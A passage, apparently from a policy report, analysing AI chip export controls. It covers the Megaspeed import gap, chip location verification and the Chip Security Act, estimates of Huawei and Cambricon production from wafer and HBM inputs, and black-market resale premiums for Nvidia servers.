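The breakdown by model is even stranger than the total. More than half of the imports, or over 68,000 GPUs, were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarises the Bloomberg report. If the 86,000 GPUs included only a few thousand Blackwells, Megaspeed had about 80,000 older GPUs on site, more than the customs records show it importing. Either those records are missing some older chips, or the 86,000 and the few thousand Blackwells come from different counts. Matching serial numbers would show which, but nobody outside Nvidia and the government seems to have the data.

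### Innocent explanations for the gap

Several lawful causes could account for some or all of the 50,000:

- **Timing.** The imports run through November 2025, when at least 17,544 GB300s arrived. If the 136,000 includes them and Nvidia counted before they came, the gap falls to about 32,500.
- **Storage.** Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. A company that buys in a hurry may have to store servers until it has enough powered space.
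- **Double counting.** The total combines two countries' imports, so a server that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia would appear twice.
- **Units.** Some Nvidia modules carry two GPUs, and a customs description may count either the module or the GPUs.
- **Lawful departures.** Megaspeed may have returned faulty servers or sold some to a permitted buyer.

Storage is the most plausible explanation for a gap this large. Both storage and diversion would fit the mismatch that Tom's Hardware describes between Megaspeed's imports and its declared data centre capacity. But storage is the easiest explanation to prove, because the owner can let someone count the chips in the warehouse.

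Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed that the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again. An Nvidia official said the company had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored chips made up the difference.

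Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is a Singapore-based company that follows the laws of every relevant country, including US export controls, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Thairath Online also reports that Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Nvidia said at the time that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China.

Later reporting weakens Nvidia's assurances. According to Stanciuc, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment. Bloomberg also found that 50,000 chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners were missing from the count Nvidia gave US officials.

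These may be the same 50,000 chips. If Nvidia's sales list omitted them, it would have contained about 86,000 chips, the number its teams catalogued. Nvidia could then have compared the two and truthfully reported that everything was in place. This is only an inference from the matching figures, but it shows why the delivery count needs to come from someone other than the party doing the inventory. The gap appeared only because Bloomberg used customs records.

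Nvidia's statements about when it cut off Megaspeed are also hard to reconcile. The company now says it banned all sales and shipments in June 2025, and the joint statement confirms that it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. Yet in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Nvidia says Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacements, but 17,544 GB300s, at about $45,000 each, seems like too many for that purpose. Server makers or resellers might have delivered chips that Nvidia had sold earlier.

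Singapore has been investigating since February 2025 whether anyone made false declarations in connection with server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). American prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia for information about Megaspeed and the alleged Supermicro diversion, according to *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* (The Jerusalem Post). Subpoenas could produce the serial numbers and delivery records needed for a proper reconciliation.

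### What nuclear accounting does differently

Nuclear inspectors have long used the same kind of calculation. They add a plant's receipts to its opening stock, subtract its recorded shipments, and compare the result with a physical count. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". In plants that process powders or liquids, it is almost never zero, because instruments have errors and material sticks to pipes. Inspectors therefore estimate how large a difference ordinary error could produce and investigate when the real one is much larger, though even a large difference does not prove theft.

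Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in solution because they are whole objects with serial numbers. They can be counted without measurement error, though the records can still contain mistakes. By this standard, a 37 percent gap is enormous and clearly justified the investigation of Megaspeed, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

Operators of nuclear plants under international safeguards must keep a ledger of every receipt and shipment, and inspectors use seals and cameras to make sure that nothing moves unnoticed between visits. Most owners of AI chips abroad have no such duties. If chips leave a site without a record, an analyst can't tell a lawful resale from a diversion. An owner with several sites could also move unsealed servers from one to the next ahead of the inspectors, who would count them more than once. Inspectors can prevent this by counting at all sites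 on the same day or by recording serial numbers.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Location verification gets around some of these problems by asking the chip itself. A trusted computer, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so:

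maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal would take at least 26 milliseconds to make that round trip through fibre.

The method works because a smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. Putting a relay next to the landmark and forwarding each question to a chip in China only adds to the delay. The random number keeps the smuggler from recording answers in advance, and the secret key keeps another computer nearby from answering in the chip's place.

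The result is a circle on the map that must contain the chip. Cable detours and router delays make the circle larger than it needs to be. A chip 300 kilometres away might take 8 milliseconds to reply, which proves only that it is within 800 kilometres. That is enough to show that a server in Malaysia is outside China, but not one in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. More landmarks help, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap, but the landmarks need to be secure and close to the chips.

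The figure of 100 kilometres is also specific to ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the full speed of light, so someone with a dedicated radio link could make a chip look closer than it is. Using 150 kilometres per millisecond instead prevents this but makes the circles larger.

The other weaknesses are harder to fix:

- A chip in a warehouse can't answer, and neither can a broken one or one that its owner keeps off the internet. Silence is therefore ambiguous, just like a gap in an inventory.
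- If someone extracts the secret key, any computer can impersonate the chip.
- A location says nothing about the user. A server in Malaysia passes the test even if a Chinese company rents all of it.

Location verification alone would therefore not have explained the Megaspeed gap, but investigators could have used it to account for every chip that responded from Southeast Asia, and then demanded to see the rest.

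### What companies offer and what they object to

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that data centre operators can install to monitor their own GPUs, including their location. This may help an honest operator prove its compliance, but a smuggler would not install it. A mandatory system would have to be harder to remove, for example by making a chip run slowly or not at all after too many missed checks. Most of the serious objections are to requirements like this.

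Nvidia appears to consider mandatory verification feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says that Nvidia representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster and the association have opposing interests in the bill, but timing a signed reply relies only on known physics.

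Critics fear that any added channel into a chip gives attackers a way in. This concern is serious if the manufacturer or a government can use the channel to change software or switch the chip off. It is much less serious for a simple timing check, in which the chip only signs a number and sends it back. The signing software could still have flaws, so outside experts would need to test it. Foreign buyers may distrust the check anyway. In 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20.

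Privacy depends on how precisely the system locates chips and who keeps the results. Customers may not want a rival, a supplier or the US government to know where their servers are and how many they own. A timing check can be limited to a rough location, since enforcing the controls mostly requires knowing whether a chip is in a forbidden country, and the operator of the landmark never sees the customer's data or models. But a record of every chip's replies would still reveal how many chips a customer has.

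The industry also worries about losing sales, but GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told congressional leaders that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The three companies, which develop location technology, acknowledged that they would benefit. Neither side has offered a measured estimate. Large losses seem unlikely in the next few years, because buyers outside China who reject Nvidia's terms would have trouble finding enough chips elsewhere, and Huawei's output is only a small fraction of Nvidia's. Faster approvals are plausible for Malaysia and the other four countries that now need licences, but only if BIS gives verified chips easier treatment.

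### The status of the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Accounts differ on how far the bill got in March 2026, but only a committee approved it that month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) dates the approval to 26 March, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* explains that the bill still needed a vote in the full House.

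Sources disagree about how the committee voted on the bill, though the difference has no legal effect. *UNANIMOUS*, by the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, gives a tally of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote, which produces no tally.

The bill's supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text includes new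 requirements for businesses to track their chips, and they expected a House vote as early as that week. The tracking requirements were not yet law on that date, because both chambers still had to pass the final bill and the president had to sign it.

Passing the bill would not necessarily lead to location verification. The version the committee approved in March requires a "chip security mechanism" but lets Commerce choose among several kinds, including location signals and on-site audits. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would apply to chips exported or transferred abroad. Chips already in a foreign data centre therefore seem not to be covered unless they are moved again.

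*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert in law, points out that this version calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could have time to prepare. If Commerce chose audits, it could fix this in its own rules by giving little warning and having inspectors pick serial numbers from the manufacturer's shipping list.

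## Estimating China's own chip production

Analysts estimate how many chips China's factories could make from the inputs they have, then compare the result with sales reports, shortages and the parts found inside finished chips. Customs records and inspections don't help with chips that China makes for itself, because those chips never cross a border and foreign officials can't visit the factories. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, does not publish production figures.

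### The production formula

A chip factory prints circuits on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across, and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. Defects ruin some dies, and the share that work is called the yield. A packaging plant then joins working dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make a finished chip. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks.

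Every finished chip needs all of its parts, so the scarcest input sets the limit:

good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of:

- good dies ÷ dies per chip
- HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- packaging capacity

Packaging capacity is the number of chips the plants can start to assemble in the period, and packaging yield is the share that survive assembly.

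### A worked example for the Ascend 910C

Suppose that in 2026 Huawei made only 910Cs and used only Chinese parts. The wafer and memory figures below come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The die area and packaging yield come from Epoch AI.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Wafers for Ascend dies | 20,000 a month |
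| Area of one die | 665 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 |
| Die yield | 18% |
| Chinese HBM | 2 million stacks a year |
| Packaging yield | 80% |

In Patel and colleagues' baseline, the chipmaker SMIC would have to set aside at most 20,000 wafers, out of about 60,000 a month of advanced capacity in 2026. They forecast 2 million stacks for CXMT, China's largest memory maker.

A wafer has 106 times the area of one die, but a standard correction for the dies lost at the round edge removes about 26, leaving 80 dies per wafer.

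Yield is the least certain input. Defects fall more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to catch one:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip that measures 137 mm². If 70 percent of those dies work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and only 18 percent of 665 mm² dies would work. The 70 percent figure is an assumption. Huawei may be able to use some flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts, which would raise the usable share.

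With these inputs:

good dies = 20,000 × 12 × 80 × 0.18 = 3.46 million

chips the dies allow = 3.46 million ÷ 2 = 1.73 million

chips the memory allows = 2 million ÷ 8 = 250,000

finished chips = 250,000 × 0.8 = 200,000

Patel and colleagues get 250,000 to 300,000 chips from the same amount of memory, so they appear not to subtract packaging losses here.

The example assumes packaging plants can keep up. China has large and experienced packaging firms, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, but there are few public estimates of how many AI chips they could assemble. Epoch AI also assumes memory will limit production through 2028, and notes that its projections would be upper bounds if packaging or dies ran short first.

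### Changing the yield and the memory supply

The next table keeps the wafers fixed and varies the other two inputs.

| Die yield | HBM stacks | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2 million | 1.73 million | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| 9% | 2 million | 864,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| 36% | 2 million | 3.46 million | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| 18% | 4 million | 1.73 million | 500,000 | 400,000 |
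| 18% | 13 million | 1.73 million | 1.63 million | 1.3 million |
| 18% | 20 million | 1.73 million | 2.5 million | 1.38 million |

Doubling the memory supply doubles chip output, but doubling the die yield doesn't increase it, because there is no memory for the extra dies. Dies would become the limit only if the yield fell below 3 percent or the memory supply reached almost 14 million stacks, seven times the forecast.

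Patel and colleagues reach the same conclusion on a larger scale. They calculate that China's advanced factories could have supported more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, compared with about 300,000 without it. Putting all 60,000 wafers a month into the formula gives 5.2 million before packaging losses, so they probably assume a yield close to 18 percent. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month", but they presumably meant per year, because that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies even without defects.

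China's requests in trade talks are consistent with this. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. This is suggestive, though negotiators may have asked for whatever they thought they could get.

Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said China's advanced factories can't meet the demand for both phone chips and AI chips. In the worked example, though, dies would limit 910C production only if SMIC gave the chip fewer than about 2,900 wafers a month, or 5 percent of its advanced capacity. That seems unlikely, but Huawei now also sells an AI chip that needs no HBM, and a wafer shortage matters more for that chip.

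Outside estimates of wafer production could also be too low. Huawei is building its own factories, and Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. More wafers would not raise 910C output while memory supply limits it, but they would make a later surge possible.

### How stockpiles hide the limits

Most of the Ascend chips that Huawei has sold so far include parts that were not made in Chinese factories. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls, according to Patel and colleagues. SMIC would need about 200,000 wafers to make that many at an 18 percent yield, or ten months of production at 20,000 wafers a month.

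Those dies could in principle have supplied every Ascend chip made in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates imply roughly 600,000 910Bs, which have one die each, and 700,000 910Cs, which have two. That comes to about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. SMIC did make some Ascend dies in those years, but we can't infer how many from the number of chips sold.

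China acquired most of its memory stockpile lawfully. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, and that China procured 13 million stacks in all. They had expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI calculates that some was left. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and used about 7.6 million of them by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for:

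2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 chips

Stockpiled parts can raise output for a year or two and then run out, so a forecast that extends the trend of 2024 and 2025 would overstate China's factory capacity. An estimate of what China can sustain should exclude every chip that needed stockpiled or smuggled parts. When the stockpile runs out, output may fall even though Chinese factories are improving, and analysts could then underestimate their capacity.

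### What a teardown can prove

The best evidence of foreign parts comes from teardowns, in which a laboratory opens a chip and examines its dies under a microscope. Factories leave recognisable traces in the size and layout of the circuits, and many dies carry their maker's markings. The research firm TechInsights used teardowns to show that Ascend chips sold as Chinese products contained TSMC dies. The 910C teardown that Epoch AI cites also found foreign memory.

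A good teardown comes close to proving who made the parts in the chip examined. It can also measure the area of a die, which is an input to the production formula. But it can't show when Huawei bought the part, since a die may sit in storage for a year or more before packaging. It also can't show who broke the law, because a TSMC die looks the same whether TSMC knew the real customer or an intermediary deceived it.

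The hardest step is generalizing from a few chips to all of them. If three randomly chosen chips all had TSMC dies, SMIC could still have supplied up to 63 percent of the total, at the usual 95 percent confidence level and using the same sampling formula that applies to inspections. With thirty such chips, that upper limit would fall to 10 percent. Laboratories rarely get a random sample, and their chips may all come from one batch.

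Epoch AI examined a purported image of the newer Ascend 950PR and noticed that the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. It concluded that Huawei probably uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. A teardown of several 950PRs could confirm this.

### The published estimates

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of about five. In June 2025 BIS put Huawei's production for the year "at or below 200,000". McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI compared several other estimates, including one from the financial analysts at Bernstein, and settled on 800,000.

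| Source | Year covered | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | 2025 | Up to 200,000 | Production, perhaps with Chinese parts only |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | Planned production |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 700,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs, half each |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs with parts from any source |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Shipments, with parts from any source |
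| Nvidia's report to the US government | 2025 | 1 million | Sales |
| McGuire | 2026 | 1 or 2 million | Two scenarios for production |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Finished chips, including ones without HBM |
| US officials | 2026 | "A few million" | Production |

Much of the spread comes from counting different things, so very different figures for the same year could all be right. For 2025 alone, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, or about 1.5 million chips in total. They expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips because of the memory shortage. Epoch AI converts its similar total into the equivalent of 530,000 H100s.

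The BIS figure is well below the other estimates. Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely in China, which would explain the difference. If it was meant to cover all Ascend chips, it was almost certainly too low. Patel and colleagues call it "significantly off the mark".

Shipments and production can differ too. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, produced 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 but sold 117,436, according to the annual report that Epoch AI used. For a fast-growing company, chips made in December may count as sales in the following year.

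The formula can test surprising claims, such as "a few million" chips in 2026. Three million 910Cs would need at least 24 million HBM stacks, but CXMT's forecast output and Huawei's leftover stockpile total fewer than 5 million, so the claim is implausible for finished 910Cs. It would be reasonable as an estimate of die capacity, since SMIC could make 6 million dies with a little over half its advanced wafers, and it is less implausible if many of the chips need no HBM.

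Nvidia's figure of 1 million is more plausible, because it is 25 percent above Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone and only about 10 percent above the total for Huawei and Cambricon.

McGuire treats 800,000 Ascends in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025 to SemiAnalysis. That range is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 with Chinese memory, so McGuire may have confused the two years.

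The mistake does little to weaken McGuire's main argument, which is about computing power. Even in the high scenario, Huawei produces about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, 880,000 H100e for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, give a similar share. Using the high end of its range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises the share to only 6 percent. Huawei's output looks much larger relative to Nvidia's when measured in number of chips, because its 1.5 million are a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million.

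### Who benefits from a high or low number

Nvidia wants to sell to China, and a high estimate of Huawei's output helps it argue that a ban only makes customers buy from a rival. Officials who support such sales have the same incentive to favour high estimates. BIS enforces the controls, which look more successful if Huawei makes few chips. McGuire argues that the controls should remain, and Patel and colleagues use their finding about memory to argue for tighter HBM controls.

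Huawei wants customers to trust that it can deliver, but it also has reason to complain of shortages when it wants more from its suppliers. Huxiu reported that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said Ascend supply falls far short of Chinese demand and urged suppliers to produce more and faster.

This is a good reason to prefer estimates with visible inputs, though it doesn't make the others wrong. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis explain their calculations in the most detail, but their estimates are not independent. Epoch AI relies mainly on SemiAnalysis for the number of 910Cs in 2025, and its 2026 model uses SemiAnalysis figures for CXMT's wafers. A better cross-check is a Wall Street Journal report, also cited by Epoch AI, that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. That matches Epoch AI's estimate, though actual shipments may differ.

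Another partial check comes from Huawei's statement in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes", large linked systems of 910Cs. If each has 384 chips, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. This figure can't settle which estimate for 2025 is right, because it leaves out the 910Cs that Huawei sells in smaller systems and covers more than one year of production.

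### The Ascend 950 and the output of 2026

Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950PR and the Ascend 950DT, have the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR has slower memory and handles the first stage of answering a request, when a model processes the user's text. That stage requires a lot of calculation but less memory speed. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, has much faster memory for training models and generating text.

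Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column below shows its chip counts converted into computing power.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
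| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips have Chinese HBM. Half have slower Chinese memory, which explains how Huawei could nearly double its output during a memory shortage. Patel and colleagues had predicted fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They mentioned slower memory as an alternative but considered it unsuitable for leading models.

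The estimate of smuggled HBM is the weakest in the table. Epoch AI treated revenue above the usual level at two Samsung distributors as payment for smuggled HBM, and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged twice as much, the quantity would be half as large. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who exposed the trade through those two companies, thought it had stopped in 2025 after they did so.

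The 950 also has smaller dies, which changes what a wafer can produce. Each chip has two dies of about 400 mm², compared with 665 mm² for the 910C. At the same defect rate, the yield would rise from 18 to 35 percent:

| Chip | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 80 | 18% | 14 | 6 |
| 950 | 143 | 35% | 50 | 13 |

A wafer of dies for the 950 therefore supports more than twice as much computing power as one for the 910C, even though each 950 is slower. McGuire thinks the slower chip may be a sign that Chinese factories are struggling. Epoch AI makes the milder suggestion that Huawei chose smaller dies to get a better yield from SMIC. Either way, Huawei would have had little reason to shrink its dies if SMIC could easily make enough large ones.

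At a 35 percent yield, the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need only about 4,400 wafers a month, or 7 percent of SMIC's expected advanced capacity. A shortage of HBM can't explain why Huawei doesn't make far more 950PRs, since they don't use it. The real yield may be lower because the 950 uses a newer SMIC process, or the wafers may be going to phone chips, as Yu's remark suggests. Memory is the clearest limit on production of Huawei's best chips, but probably not the only limit on its total output.

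### Cambricon and smaller suppliers

Cambricon is easier to measure than Huawei because it is a listed company. Epoch AI started from the 117,436 chips that Cambricon sold in 2025 and subtracted about 7,200 small chips meant for devices outside data centres. That left about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip, up from 25,000 in 2024. At 0.26 H100e each, they amount to about 29,000 H100e, or 5 percent of Huawei's total for 2025.

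Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, including up to 300,000 of the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. That would be a huge increase, and the company may well miss the target. Its latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*).

Smaller firms are growing too. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips in 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). IDC's market data for 2025 imply about 1.6 million Chinese AI cards, while Epoch AI's figures for Huawei and Cambricon total 910,000. Smaller firms may explain part of this gap between sales-based and production-based estimates. IDC may also count weaker cards that production estimates leave out.

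### Signs that the memory limit is ending

CXMT has started to make HBM3E, a type of HBM that Nvidia's H200 uses, but so far only in small amounts. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported the first output in August 2026. In late October, Popa relayed a Reuters report that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3.

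Currently, yield matters much more for memory than for processor dies. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 70 percent, the same wafers would produce 2.8 times as much HBM, and Huawei could make 2.8 times as many chips that depend on it.

New factory lines also take time to affect output. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would greatly overstate production in 2026, because CXMT would reach that rate only in December and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Allowing for both delays cut Epoch AI's estimate of Ascends with Chinese HBM by a factor of four, from nearly a million chips to 240,000.

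A signpost is an observable event or value, named in advance, that shows an assumption behind a rule is failing. The HBM controls assume that China can't make enough good memory. The thresholds below are judgement calls, but each would be hard to reach if that assumption still held.

| Signpost | Position in late 2026 | Sign that the limit is ending |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM3E yield | 20 to 30% | Above 50% for several quarters |
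| CXMT's wafers for HBM | 30,000 a month forecast for the end of the year | 55,000 a month well before the end of 2027 |
| Huawei's product mix | About half its chips have no HBM | Most chips have Chinese HBM |
| Teardowns of new Ascends | Foreign HBM in the 910C | Chinese HBM in chips from many batches |

Tom's Hardware expects mass production at CXMT to be possible in 2027 (*CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*). An announcement of mass production would be weaker evidence than any row of the table, because a company can use the term for a production line that still has to discard most of its output.

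Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times the 96 gigabytes that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DTs of 2026, so the Chinese HBM that supports 240,000 of those would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has moved the launch forward by three quarters, but an earlier launch does not mean that Huawei has the memory to build the chip in quantity.

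Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves, according to a report in The Information relayed by Stan (2026) in *HBM smuggling*. Large sales of the 960DT would therefore not show that Chinese memory had caught up, unless teardowns also found Chinese HBM inside.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* that Huawei plans to present its own HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027. A conference paper can show that the design works, but not how many stacks a factory can make or at what yield.

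Huawei would still trail Nvidia even if the memory shortage clearly ended. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and expects that gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios gives an overall gap in computing power that falls from about 200 times to about 100, with slow processors replacing scarce memory as a major cause.

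## Prices, purchases and AI models inside China

Prices and purchases help show whether Chinese buyers have as much computing power as they want. Estimates of production and smuggling only count chips. If replacements had fully made up for the controls, few Chinese companies would pay far above the American price for a banned server. But Beijing also restricts what these companies may buy, which affects almost every figure in this section.

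### The resale premium

The resale premium is the extra that buyers in China pay for a restricted chip:

premium = price in China ÷ price outside China − 1

Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases gives both a purchase price and a resale price for two sellers, known as Leslie Zhou and Mike.

| Seller | Chips | Bought for | Resold for | Premium | Resale price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Zhou | About 2,000 | $50 million | $103 million | 106% | $51,500 |
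| Mike | 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | 28% | $47,900 |

The resale prices per chip are close, but the two premiums are far apart because Zhou paid about $25,000 a chip and Mike paid $37,500. The smuggled order of 2,400 H100s that Nvidia staff inspected also cost $50,000 a chip. These cases therefore give a decent idea of what Chinese buyers paid but not of what smugglers earned. Epoch AI puts resale prices generally at 50 to 100 percent above the server maker's price.

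More recent prices are for the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, sold in servers of eight. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in April that a server cost about 7 million yuan in China, up from 4 million in late 2025. The American price rose only from about $500,000 to $550,000. By July the Chinese price had passed 8 million yuan, according to traders interviewed by the Financial Times. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, which summarises the interviews, gives a typical American price of about $400,000. The table converts yuan at April's rate of 6.83 to the dollar and uses April's American price for July as well.

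| Date | Price in China | Premium over the $500,000 to $550,000 price | Premium over the $400,000 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 17% | 46% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 86% | 156% |
| July 2026 | 8 million yuan | 113% | 193% |

The size of the premium depends heavily on which American price one uses, but it rose steeply either way. The premium also understates how much buyers want the chips, because Nvidia does not service or support smuggled servers, which should make them worth less than the same servers with support.

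When the premium rises, the same amount of money buys fewer smuggled chips. At the late 2025 price, $1 billion bought about 13,700 B300s, but in July it bought only about 6,800. Equal dollar figures in two smuggling investigations may therefore represent different numbers of chips.

### Supply, demand and rents

Prices rise when supply shrinks or when demand grows, and both happened in 2026. Pan and colleagues' sources said prices had climbed since early in the year but rose sharply once enforcement put pressure on the grey market. They linked the scarcity to the charges against Supermicro's co-founder in March. Demand also grew very fast. The AI developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times the December level.

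Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that the price of servers with the A100, a chip from 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 yuan between late 2025 and July 2026. Buyers also modified gaming chips to run AI models. Companies would be unlikely to pay this much for old chips or modify gaming chips if they could easily get enough good Chinese chips.

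Rents are in some ways a better measure than purchase prices. A company that fears a future ban may overpay for a server it can keep, but it has less reason to overpay for temporary use. Pan and colleagues report rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. If that is for one B300 server, it comes to about $4.76 per chip per hour, and a buyer who paid 7 million yuan would need 37 months to recover the price at that rent, excluding electricity costs. Rents inside China now match or exceed American ones, according to a Financial Times survey reported by Tom's Hardware. They used to be lower because smuggled chips were abundant.

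### What a change in the premium means

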